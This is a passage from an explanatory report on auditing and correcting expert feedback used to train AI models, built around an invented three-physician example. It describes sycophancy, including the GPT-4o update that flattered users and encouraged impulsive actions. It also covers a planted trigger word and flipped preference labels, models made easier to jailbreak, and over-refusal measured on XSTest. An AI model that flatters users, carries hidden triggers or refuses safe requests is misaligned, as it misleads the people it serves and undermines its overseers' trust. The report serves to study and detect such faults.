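A detailed record can expose the experts to legal and professional risk. Suppose A passes an answer that tells a man to rest at home, the updated model gives similar advice to someone else, and that person dies. A lawyer or licensing board might then want to know who passed the answer. Whether A would be liable is uncertain, since she never treated the patient and many other verdicts shaped the model, but the possibility alone could change how she judges. It would be safest for her to fail every answer that advises someone to stay at home, and the model would then be trained on her fear of lawsuits as well as her medical judgment.

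The developer can also put pressure on experts whose dissent it can see. If B keeps failing answers that the product team likes, B may worry about losing the next contract. No study seems to have measured how much traceability changes experts' verdicts. A developer could find out by randomly assigning physicians to work under their own names or under a code that the company can't link to them.

Projects vary widely in how much they disclose about the people who give feedback. *SubjECTive-QA* (2024), a dataset about companies' calls with investors, publishes its annotators' names, ages and education. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gathered preferences from 3,603 people in five countries, published the instructions it gave them, and told them not to enter anything that could identify them. Members of a small expert panel are harder to keep anonymous than members of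 a group that size. Colleagues might recognise an emergency physician in a particular town from her specialty and years of experience, but an auditor needs some of those details to judge whether she was qualified.

Hashing A's licence number would not hide her identity, because anyone could hash every number on the public register and look for a match. A random code is safer, and an independent body, such as a professional association, could keep the list linking codes to names and open it only under written conditions. EU data protection law would still treat A's record as personal data for anyone able to link it to her. Keeping her name out of the permanent log also allows the link to be deleted later, although nobody could then question her about her verdicts.

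Trade secrecy raises a different problem, since rubrics and difficult test questions can be valuable to competitors. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests trusted verifiers with a legal duty of secrecy. They don't need to see everything, but they should choose the records themselves, after the developer has committed to the root hash. A sample chosen by the developer would prove very little, but if 20 of the 400 records are faulty, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them about 94% of the time.

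### Can an auditor find a planted fault?

Developers have no common format for these records. The 26 categories that Kunilovskaya and colleagues use could be a starting point, but they describe whole annotation tasks and have no place for an individual verdict, the rubric version used to reach it or the checkpoint that training produced. Without a shared format, an auditor has to learn each company's system separately and can't easily tell a missing field from one the company keeps elsewhere.

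There also seems to be no study of whether auditors can use such records to find faults in expert feedback. Researchers could test this by making several copies of the 400 records, leaving some unchanged to measure false alarms and planting a different fault in each of the others. The faults could include 20 flipped labels, a criterion that changes halfway through without a new version number, missing verdicts from B on frail patients, reasons attributed to C that a chatbot wrote, and a model that was also trained on 30 undeclared examples.

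Some auditors would get the complete records and others only the kind of summary that appears in a system card. The researchers would compare how many faults each group found and how long each group took. They could then remove one field at a time from the records. If auditors found the missing verdicts just as often without the physicians' written reasons, for example, a developer could ask for reasons on only a sample of answers and have the physicians use the time saved to give more verdicts.

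## Finding which feedback caused which change

Suppose the developer has complete records for the work of A, B and C, and the share of people with minor symptoms whom the model sends to hospital rises from 20% to 31% after the update, which nobody wanted. Every verdict in the records went into the same training run, so the developer can't tell from them which verdicts caused the rise.

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. They are all designed to estimate a causal effect, which is how differently the model would behave if particular feedback had been absent. That effect depends on what would have replaced the feedback. If the developer would otherwise have hired a fourth physician with the same views as A, then hiring A made no difference to the model, even if training on her verdicts changed it a lot. Most methods are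 based on the assumption that nothing would have replaced the feedback.

### Leaving out one physician

The most direct test is to leave the feedback out and train again. Suppose the developer trains a reward model on all 1,200 individual verdicts (a majority vote would produce ties once one physician was gone) and then trains the language model with it. The developer repeats the whole process without A's verdicts, then without B's, then without C's. Each version needs several runs with different seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the examples, because two runs on identical data can produce different models. Four versions with three seeds each make 12 trainings. These invented results show how often each model sends people with minor symptoms to hospital:

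| Verdicts used | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three physicians | 31% | 35% | 27% | 31% |
| Without A | 21% | 26% | 19% | 22% |
| Without B | 34% | 37% | 34% | 35% |
| Without C | 33% | 30% | 27% | 30% |

Leaving out A lowers the rate by 9 points on average. Runs with the same seed differ by 10, 9 and 8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6.5 to 11.5. A's verdicts therefore caused much of the rise. Leaving out B raises the rate by 4 points, but the interval runs from a fall of about 3 to a rise of about 11. Three seeds are too few to tell whether B's verdicts held the rate down, and they provide even less evidence about C.

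Each of these runs also has a third less data than the full run, which could change the model regardless of whose verdicts are missing. Three more runs, each leaving out 400 randomly chosen verdicts, would show how large that effect is.

A's verdicts seem to have added 9 points, B's to have removed 4, and C's to have added 1. These effects total 6 points, but the rate rose by 11. If A and C often gave the same verdict, leaving out C changes little because the model can still learn the same thing from A's verdicts. The developer can find this overlap by also training on each physician's verdicts alone, which takes nine more runs. Suppose the rate is then 34% with A alone, 19% with B alone and 26% with C alone. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each physician's effect over every order in which the three could have joined the project. It gives A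 11 points, B −3 and C 3, which add up to 11 and show that C's verdicts mattered more than the first test suggested.

### Why one verdict may have no stable effect

The same test is impractical for a single verdict. If 1,200 verdicts raise the rate by 11 points, the average verdict raises it by about 0.009 points, while runs on the same data differ by several points. The developer would need about three million runs with an average verdict and three million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect.

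Even with unlimited computing power, the answer could depend on which other verdicts were in the data. Suppose A failed two nearly identical answers that told people with chest pain to rest. Removing either verdict changes nothing, because the other has the same effect, but removing both might change the model's advice. Two verdicts can also matter only in combination. If a physician passes "see your doctor" for jaw pain alone and fails it for jaw pain with sweating, the model can learn from the pair that sweating matters, which it could not learn from either verdict alone. The Shapley value is a convention for splitting credit between the two verdicts, and does not predict what would happen if the developer deleted one.

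In reinforcement learning, the effect of one verdict also depends on what happens later in the run, because changing the reward model changes which answers the language model writes next.

### Estimates without retraining

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate what would happen if one example counted slightly more in training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, use this formula:

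influence of example i on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(zᵢ, θ)

θ is the model's weights, and f is the behaviour of interest, such as the log probability of hospital advice on a set of test messages. ∇f(θ) is the direction in which changing the weights would raise f fastest. L(zᵢ, θ) is the training penalty on example i, and its gradient ∇L is the direction that would raise that penalty fastest, so training on the example pushes the weights the opposite way. H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the total penalty curves around the trained weights. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for weights moving further when the other examples barely constrain them. A positive result means that counting the example more heavily in training should increase f. To predict the effect of deleting one of N examples, the developer divides the result by −N.

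The estimate works well for small changes but can be badly wrong for large ones. For example, if training sets a model's only weight to the average of 400 verdicts, of which 200 are 1 and 200 are 0, the weight is 0.5. Deleting one of the 1s lowers it to 0.49875, almost exactly as the formula predicts. If all 200 are deleted, the formula predicts a weight of 0.25, but the weight actually falls to 0, because each deletion makes the remaining 1s matter more.

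Koh, Ang and colleagues found similar errors when they removed large groups from real datasets (*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, 2019). The estimates were often far from the actual effects but correlated surprisingly well with them. The researchers also proved that this correlation holds only under certain conditions. A developer might therefore use influence functions to guess which physician had the most effect, but not how large the effect was.

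For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers approximate it or avoid it. TracIn avoids it by using checkpoints saved during training:

score = sum over checkpoints of [learning rate × (gradient for the test case · gradient for the training example)]

The product in round brackets is positive when a small step that improves the model on the training example would also improve it on the test case. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to compress it, corrects for directions that many examples share, and averages the results over several trained models.

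TRAK's accuracy depends on how much it compresses each gradient. In one experiment in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), TRAK identified the most influential training point in 68% of cases when it compressed each gradient to 1,350 numbers, but in only 26% when it compressed each to 450. However, *TRAK* (2023) reports that in the original tests, accuracy rose at first as this number increased and then fell. A developer can't choose a safe setting in advance, so they have to check the estimates against some real retraining.

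### Influence functions on human preferences

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies influence functions to reward models trained on people's comparisons. Given a small set of comparisons that the developer trusts, the method estimates whether each training comparison raised or lowered the reward model's error on that set.

In the main test, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. They then tried to find the flipped labels using a trusted set in which the better answers were short. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, influence functions scored 0.80, and other methods that rank examples scored about 0.6. Influence functions scored 0.71 on labels flipped to favour flattery and agreement.

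In the original, unflipped data, people reviewed the 100 comparisons that influence functions rated most harmful and judged 47 of the labels wrong, 38 right and 15 to be ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged only 13 wrong. The method is therefore a good way to choose which verdicts physicians should reread, but deleting everything it flags would throw away many correct ones.

Fifty trusted comparisons were enough for this test, and A, B and C could easily provide that many. But the trusted set has to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues drew the set from a different dataset, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.62.

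The researchers also simulated an expert and a non-expert who weighted correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently, and used influence functions to correct the non-expert's weights. Agreement with the expert's labels rose by 15.8%. However, both labellers were formulas that used the same scores for each quality, so they differed only in their weights. Real physicians may also disagree about whether an answer is correct, and the method was not tested on that kind of disagreement in the simulation.

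### Comparing directions in activation space

When a language model reads a text, its internal layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. Probe-based attribution uses these instead of gradients. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, start with a prompt that the model answers differently after training on preferences. They feed both answers to the model from before that training and subtract the average activations. They do the same for the two answers in each preference pair:

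behaviour direction = activations for the new answer − activations for the old answer

pair direction = activations for the preferred answer − activations for the rejected answer

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if the pair pushes the model in exactly the direction its behaviour moved, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

Xiao and Aranguri used the method on OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developer publishes the training data and intermediate versions. The preference data contained 378,341 pairs of answers, and an automated grader had chosen the better answer in each pair. They grouped prompts and pairs with similar directions and found several changes without knowing what to look for. The model had started to put section titles in bold, answer "Hi" at length, and comply with some harmful requests when the user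 added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

They studied this last change in the 7-billion-parameter version, which gave harmful answers to 7.6% of such requests. They removed the highest-ranked pairs, or switched the preferred and rejected answers, and trained again. The table compares their method with LESS, which uses gradients, and with a language model that rated how toxic each answer was:

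| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% | none |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% | $320 |
| Language model rating toxicity | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% | $500 |
| Activation directions | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% | $30 |

With 30,000 pairs, activation directions gave the best results at the lowest cost. Removing the selected pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, and switching them gave a 78% reduction. But switching 30,000 random pairs also gave a reduction of about 35%, so the ranking doesn't account for the whole effect. With only 3,000 pairs, both other methods did better than activation directions. The results for random removal range from 6.7% to 8.2%, although the reported margins of error are only about half a point. Those margins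 cover differences between prompts, not between training runs, so small gaps in the table may be noise.

The top-ranked pairs were mostly harmful requests in which the grader had preferred the answer that complied. Twenty language models had written the answers, and a few of them had written many of the ones in these pairs. When Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair from the four most over-represented models, harmful answers fell to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on how they had ranked the pairs. The best of these results was better than any they got by removing or switching individual pairs. Removing all of a model's pairs is much like leaving out a physician.

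### A planted cause that attribution could not find reliably

A developer can test an attribution method by planting a cause and checking whether the method finds it. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) did this for reinforcement learning, using an evaluation tool called BehaviorTrace. The planted behaviour was for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT".

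Ten supervised examples gave the model a weak link between the two words. Nautiyal then gave a bonus to about half of the answers containing "QZXBT" during the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. An earlier, closely matched experiment had confirmed that such bonuses cause the behaviour. Removing the rewarded answers made the behaviour 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less common across three seeds, while removing the same number of random answers had no effect.

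Ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients, without any information about the behaviour, worked about as well as the attribution methods. Rewarded answers made up 38 to 42% of the answers the attribution methods ranked highest, compared with about 9% expected by chance. The gradient-size control scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and matched or beat the best attribution method on two of the three seeds.

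The training algorithm learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same question. The bonus created such differences, so the steps with bonuses had larger gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned something, but within those steps, every method performed at about chance in identifying the answers that taught it the behaviour.

Nautiyal then scored individual answers and corrected for fluency, since the model by now found answers with "QZXBT" more natural than those without it. In this table of results, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

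| Seed | Score from gradient direction | Score from gradient size | How often the final model showed the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 70% |

A researcher who ran only seed 1 would conclude that the responsible answers can be identified by direction but not by size, whereas seed 0 alone would suggest the reverse. When Nautiyal generated fresh answers from the seed 1 model, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, no longer clearly above chance. The strength of the planted behaviour also varied from 40% to 100% under identical settings.

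On all three seeds, the gradient from the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed partly in the direction of the behaviour, with cosines of 0.11 to 0.30, when Nautiyal measured that direction in answers where the word occurred naturally. The cosines were between −0.11 and 0 when Nautiyal measured the direction by putting the word at the start of a reply. Attribution might therefore work better on the few words that carry a behaviour than on whole answers, where other text obscures the signal. If A had marked the dangerous sentence in each answer, a developer could try this with her feedback.

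BehaviorTrace is a small, single-author study that used one small model and an artificial trigger that a simple text search could find. Its analysis of individual answers used new answers generated from a saved checkpoint instead of the ones produced during training. The study shows how easily failed attribution can look successful, but it doesn't show that attribution always fails in reinforcement learning.

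Gradient size could mislead a developer about physicians too. In the earlier example, the reward model gave an 82% chance that a physician would prefer the ambulance answer to the dentist answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a verdict for the dentist answer produces a gradient about 4.5 times as large as a verdict for the ambulance answer. If B dissents often, an attribution method may rank B's verdicts highly just because they are unusual. The developer should check whether gradient size alone gives the same ranking, and repeat the analysis with several seeds.

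### When no small set of examples is to blame

Some behaviours may not be traceable to particular training examples. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They asked models 1,000 factual questions and then objected to the correct answers in 11 ways. OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) gave in 12% of the time before training on preferences and 32% of the time afterwards.

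The preference data contained no example of a model abandoning a correct answer under pressure. When exactly one answer in a pair accepted a user's false claim, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time, so if anything, the visible content trained the model to resist false claims.

The cause seems to have been which models wrote the answers. In about half the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while training on the same pairs with all the labels reversed produced 0.6%. In 15 further experiments with answers from different pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in sycophancy after training.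 Training on the preferences made the model more like the one that wrote the preferred answers, even in ways that no single answer revealed.

Blank and colleagues used Xiao and Aranguri's method to remove up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, but sycophancy did not fall. A random 75,000 pairs from the half written by the two Qwen models were enough to produce the full effect. The researchers infer that a developer could delete over 70% of the dataset without reducing sycophancy, although this assumes the remaining pairs come from that half. They tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions.

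Human preferences may work differently. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human choices and found that the preferred answers were only slightly more validating on average. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Pressure to agree varied with the subject, the dataset and whether the user was right, so this pressure may be easier to locate in human data.

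If one physician wrote every preferred answer and the old model wrote every rejected one, the updated model could pick up any habit that distinguishes her writing from the old model's, including habits that nobody judged. Deleting her most suspicious answers would not help, but having several physicians write the preferred answers might.

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found the same difficulty in supervised fine-tuning. They trained OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including a habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that various attribution methods ranked highest. This clearly worked better than removing examples at random for only one behaviour, refusing harmful requests. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained phrases about feelings being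 valid, yet removing the top-ranked 10% did not make the model use such phrases less.

Some of the methods did work when the cause was concentrated in one set of examples. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones, and it gave harmful answers on other subjects 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language model rated worst eliminated these harmful answers. Using a simple classifier trained on activations to choose which examples to remove reduced the rate to 2.7%. Using influence functions reduced it only to 12.2%, barely better than the 13.9% from random removal.

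Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training taught the model most of the seven behaviours as parts of an assistant's personality, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out. Training only on coding problems produced every behaviour except refusal to some degree. Their experiments approximated the real training process using less compute, so full training might teach some behaviours more directly.

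A developer can check whether the cause of a problem is spread across many verdicts before looking for individual verdicts that caused it. If several different random samples of 300 of the 1,200 verdicts each make the model send too many people to hospital, deleting a few verdicts probably won't fix the problem. The developer should then look for something all the verdicts share, such as the instructions or how the developer chose the cases.

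### Correcting the feedback

Suppose the developer traces the rise in hospital advice to 60 of A's verdicts on minor chest pain, and other physicians agree that those verdicts were wrong. Rolling back to the old model is the quickest way to stop the harm, but it also loses everything useful the model learned from the other 1,140 verdicts.

Retraining from the old model without the 60 verdicts keeps those benefits. The developer must also retrain the reward model, because it learned from the same verdicts, as well as any grader tuned on those verdicts and any later model built on the faulty update. The provenance records should show which graders and models are affected.

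Correcting the verdicts may work better than deleting them. Luo and colleagues tried to make four models more willing to admit that a question had no reliable answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the supervised fine-tuning examples. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their answers with ones that declined to answer had a much stronger effect, and it also had a stronger effect than replacing the same number of randomly chosen answers.

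In a safety test on a 7-billion-parameter model, rewriting selected answers as refusals raised the score on one set of harmful requests from 0.79 to 0.88. Rewriting random answers gave 0.80, and deleting answers left the score at about 0.78. The score on XSTest, which checks whether models refuse safe requests, fell from 0.52 to 0.25. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had become too cautious. But one version trained to comply with harmful requests also scored 0.25, so something other than excessive caution may explain part of the fall.

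If rewriting examples fixes a model's behaviour, that doesn't prove the original examples caused it. If the developer replaces A's 60 verdicts and the model's advice improves, the new verdicts had an effect, but the old ones may have had none. To test whether the old verdicts caused the problem, the developer has to remove them and compare the result with removing verdicts at random.

Corrections can also damage a model's other abilities. When Xiao and Aranguri switched 30,000 pairs, the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever method they used to choose the pairs. Removing pairs did not cause this drop.

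The developer can also use unlearning, which means training the faulty model further to undo what it learned, for example by making it less likely to send people with minor chest pain to hospital. This takes less compute than retraining from scratch, but it may only suppress the old behaviour, and only in the situations that the new training covers.

### Showing that the effect is gone

The natural comparison for a corrected model is a clean model that never learned from the wrong verdicts. If the clean model sends 22% of people with minor symptoms to hospital and the corrected one sends 23%, that suggests the correction worked. But finding no significant difference after three runs of each would be weak evidence, because such a small test could easily miss a difference of several points. To rule out a difference of more than 2 points either way, the developer would need about 31 runs of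 each, even if the two averages were identical. This assumes that runs vary as much as those with all three physicians in the invented table.

A model may still have a suppressed habit even when its average scores match those of another model. One way to check is to try to bring the habit back. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, researchers filtered dangerous biology out of models' early training data, then trained those models on 300 million tokens of the kind of biology papers they had removed. The models' scores on a test of dangerous knowledge rose but remained noticeably below those of models trained without the filter.

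A developer could adapt this by training the corrected model and the clean model on the same few wrong verdicts, perhaps 10 of the 60. If the corrected model returns to its old advice much faster than the clean model picks it up, the unlearning only suppressed the habit. If both change at about the same rate, the test shows no sign that the habit survived.

This test requires a clean model, and a developer who has one can simply release it. The test is therefore most useful for trying out an unlearning method before relying on it for a model that is too expensive to retrain. The developer could train a small model on some deliberately wrong verdicts, use the method to remove their effect, and compare the result with a clean copy.

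## Testing whether the update does what the expert meant

Even after the developer removes the effect of wrong verdicts, the model may have learned the wrong thing from the correct ones. Physicians A, B and C all failed the answer that sent a man with an aching jaw to a dentist. The model could learn from this to send everyone with jaw pain to hospital, to send everyone who sweats there, or just to stop mentioning dentists. All of these lessons fit the verdicts, so the developer needs a statement of what the physicians meant before testing whether the model learned it.

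### Turning intent into predictions

Before training, the physicians can list which answers should change, which should stay the same, and why. An invented statement for the man with the aching jaw might look like this:

| Message | Old advice | Advice after the update | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with an aching jaw and sweating | See a dentist | Call an ambulance | The pain may come from the heart |
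| Aching jaw since a filling yesterday, no other symptoms | Phone the dentist | No change | The filling explains the pain |
| Healthy adult with a cold | Rest at home | No change | Urgent care would not help |
| Question about a drug dose | Current answer | No change | The feedback was not about doses |

The developer can use the expert's reasons to test the model on cases that nobody listed. If the expert is worried about a heart problem, for example, the model's advice should also change for an aching left arm with sweating. The statement of what the expert meant also needs limits, such as a rise of no more than 3 percentage points in needless referrals. Without limits, the developer could call almost any result a success.

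When the physicians disagree, the statement should keep their predictions separate. If B thinks frail patients with mild symptoms should stay at home and A does not, the results can show whose prediction came true.

Experts often discover their criteria only while grading, as participants in the EvalGen study did. The physicians can therefore revise the statement after reading practice answers from the old model, but they should stop revising it before anyone sees answers from the new one.

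### Old against new, judged blind

The first test is whether A prefers the new model's answers. Suppose the developer has 200 held-out messages describing possibly urgent symptoms. For each message, A reads an answer from the old model and one from the new model, in random order and without labels, and passes or fails each. Because she judges both on the same day, a change in her standard since January can't be mistaken for a change in the model. B then does the same. An answer has improved if the old one failed and the new one passed, and worsened if the reverse happened.

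| Physician | Answers that improve | Answers that worsen | Net gain (95% confidence interval) | Exact McNemar test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 12 | 11 points (4.5 to 17.5) | p ≈ 0.002 |
| B | 24 | 22 | 1 point (−5.6 to 7.6) | p ≈ 0.88 |

The update clearly helped by A's standard but achieved almost nothing by B's. The majority labels used in training matched A's verdicts more often than B's, so we would expect the model to move towards A. But the developer can't claim that the update does what the panel wanted. A significant result for A and a non-significant one for B don't by themselves prove that the two physicians differ. Comparing them directly gives a gap of 10 points, with an interval from about 1 to 19 if their changes of verdict are unrelated.

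Blinding can fail if the new model has a recognisable style. The developer can check for this by asking A to guess which answer came from the new model. If she is right much more than half the time, her verdicts may partly reflect what she hoped the update would do.

Physician D, who gave no feedback, should then repeat the comparison. A may like the new answers because they repeat phrases from her comments, which D has no reason to favor. If D also sees a clear gain, the model has probably learned something that other physicians value. If D's results look like B's, the model may have learned A's personal preferences. Several outside physicians would be better than one, since a single outsider could share A's views or B's.

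### Changing one fact at a time

A model can pass these comparisons just by recommending hospital more often. To detect this, the developer can write minimal pairs, which are two messages that differ in one relevant fact, such as "My jaw aches and I've been sweating since breakfast" and "My jaw aches and I had a filling yesterday." The model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both messages correctly, so a model that sends everyone to hospital gets no credit even though it answers half the messages correctly. The advice should also stay the same when the developer changes an irrelevant fact, such as the man's name or the day of the week.

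Paraphrases test whether the lesson depends on the wording. The man might write "my jaw's killing me and I'm dripping", write in Spanish, or mention the sweating only in his tenth message, after a long discussion of toothpaste. The physicians should confirm that each version describes the same medical situation.

Training on human judgements can improve the intended behaviour and still leave a model vulnerable to different wording. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with direct preference optimization on 251,334 judgements by ordinary people about everyday moral situations. The models soon gave the intended judgement 69 to 78% of the time, but they became easier to trick into harmful behaviour. On HarmBench, which tests this, the share of successful attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model rose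 from 26.2% to 37.6%. Scores rose on two tests of moral judgement in English but fell on a Chinese test of harmlessness. Attackers choose their wording to deceive the model, so these results don't show how often a model would fail on an ordinary paraphrase from a worried patient.

### Cases that should stay the same

The developer also needs test cases that resemble the ones the update is meant to change, but where the advice should stay the same. Suppose the physicians agree that the symptoms in 200 messages don't need urgent care. The old model recommends urgent care in 18 of these cases (9%) and the new one in 42 (21%). Even if the two sets of cases didn't overlap, the p-value would be about 0.003. The update has overshot, since the rise of 12 points far exceeds the limit of 3.

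The harm depends on how common each kind of message is. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 real messages describe possibly urgent symptoms and the other 950 do not. The update would then improve 5 or 6 answers by A's standard and send 114 more people to urgent care needlessly, or about 21 for each improvement. If missing an emergency is nine times as bad as a needless visit, the update does more harm than good, even if every improvement prevents a missed emergency. This is easy to miss when the two test sets are the same size, because a gain of 11 points and a loss of 12 look nearly balanced.

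Wider regression tests cover everything the physicians wanted to leave alone, such as drug doses, mathematics and the model's refusal of dangerous requests, because a correction can easily break something that worked. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models feedback on failed attempts and let them try again. Some revisions dealt with every point in the feedback but broke requirements that the previous attempt had met. Those models revised their answers within a conversation, without any change to their weights. A weight update affects every later conversation, so retesting what worked before is even more important.

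### A control trained on shuffled verdicts

Some of the improvement may not be due to the physicians. Further training on health questions could bring out medical knowledge the model already had, whatever the verdicts were.

In mathematics, even meaningless rewards have produced large gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The test may have been in the Qwen model's early training data, since the model could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model could complete only 3.8%. The training algorithm may also strengthen behaviour that the model already tends to produce. *Probe with Participation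 Trophies* (2026) suggests that the prompt draws out useful behaviour and random rewards then reinforce some of it. Training on strings of random tokens gave much better results when they came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

To measure this effect, the developer can randomly reassign the verdicts among the answers and train a control model on the same prompts and answers, with the same settings. The numbers of passes and fails stay the same, but the verdicts no longer depend on the answers. Leaving out a physician, by contrast, also reduces the amount of data. Suppose A finds that 21 answers improve and 15 worsen under the control model, a net gain of 6. The real update had a net gain of 22, so about 16 of those come from which verdict each answer received.

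The way the developer shuffles the verdicts determines what the control can show. Shuffling all 400 together prevents the control model from learning that answers about chest pain fail more often than answers about colds. If the developer shuffles only within each group of symptoms, the control model can still learn this, and the comparison tests whether the real update learned anything more specific.

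Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared several such controls in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*. They trained a small model to write better code, then had it choose between two ordinary words, such as "tie" and "jacket", in prompts that had nothing to do with code. A copy of the original model trained on 5,664 of these choices solved 51.2% of the problems in a coding test. A copy trained on the same choices, shuffled among the prompts, solved 46.2%. Under a stricter control, which also kept the number of choices that differed from the original model's, a copy solved 45.9%. The information about coding was therefore in which word went with which prompt, not in the words themselves or how often they appeared.

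One shuffle isn't enough, because it could match the real verdicts unusually well by chance. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) used ten shuffled controls for each of four combinations of model and dataset. Training with real preferences improved the models' ability to tell preferred answers from others more than any of the 40 controls did. It also made the models worse at predicting what people write, but all 40 controls did so at least as much, so that side effect doesn't depend on what people preferred. With ten controls, the real update would rank first by chance one time in 11, so a developer who wants the usual 5% threshold needs 19. That may be practical for small models, but the developer of a large one may have to settle for two or three controls and weaker evidence.

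A control can also reproduce part of the intended effect. Li and colleagues developed a training method that makes a model's internal representations of moral situations more like people's judgements. It reduced successful attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model by 11.45 points, while a control version with shuffled judgements reduced them by 2.34. However, they tested the control at the point in training when it best matched the real judgements, so it used some information from those judgements.

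### When the expert is inconsistent

In January, A contradicted 20% of her own verdicts within a week. If her verdicts in the blind test were equally noisy, about 20 of the 200 answers would seem to improve and 20 to worsen even if the update had no effect. She marked only 12 as worse, perhaps because reading both answers together made her more consistent, and all 12 could be due to chance. The developer should ask her to judge those answers again before concluding that the update damaged them. Including some pairs of identical answers would show how often she sees a difference that isn't there.

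Random errors also make a real gain look smaller. If A wrongly passes bad answers and wrongly fails good ones at the same rate e, and her errors are independent, then:

true net gain = measured net gain / (1 − 2e)

If she contradicts 20% of her verdicts, e is about 0.11, so a measured gain of 11 points would suggest a true gain of about 14. The confidence interval widens in the same proportion, so the correction doesn't strengthen the evidence.

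The usual correction for attenuation does the same for correlations between scores:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose a reward model's scores correlate at 0.60 with A's scores on held-out answers. The reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so its reliability is 1. If A's reliability is 0.59, as it was for the Duke researchers who rated the same idea twice, the corrected correlation is 0.60/√0.59, or 0.78. Even a reward model that had learned A's standard perfectly would have an observed correlation of only about 0.77, so a developer who required 0.90 would wrongly reject it.

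The correction depends on an accurate estimate of reliability. The confidence interval for the Duke figure runs from 0.35 to 0.76. The corrected correlation is 1.01, which is impossible, at the lower end and 0.69 at the upper end. The correction also accounts only for random error. If A and the reward model both favour long answers, this shared bias raises the observed correlation, and the correction raises it further.

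### Tests that share the rubric's faults

The invented rubric for the woman with a swollen calf gave a higher score to an answer that left her at home than to one that sent her to hospital. Suppose the developer trains on this rubric and then uses it to grade the new model on 500 held-out messages. The average score could rise from 0.50 to 0.75 while the model sends fewer people with possible clots to hospital. This test can show that the model didn't just memorise its training cases, but it can't reveal the wrong weight because it uses the same rubric as the training. Testing on 5,000 messages would make the average score more precise but still wouldn't reveal the error.

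Reversing the criteria only catches a grader that misapplies them, so it would not catch this fault either, because the grader is applying the rubric correctly. OpenAI's automated scores for sensitive conversations may have the same weakness, since OpenAI used its taxonomies to guide both training and testing. A more independent test would be to ask physicians who have never seen the rubric whether they would be happy for one of their own patients to receive the answer. Testing against old cases with known outcomes would be better still.

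### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that looked good on most of the company's measures before release, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The feedback came from ordinary users rather than domain experts, but the account shows how tests can miss an unintended change.

OpenAI was training GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning on several reward signals. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been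 keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

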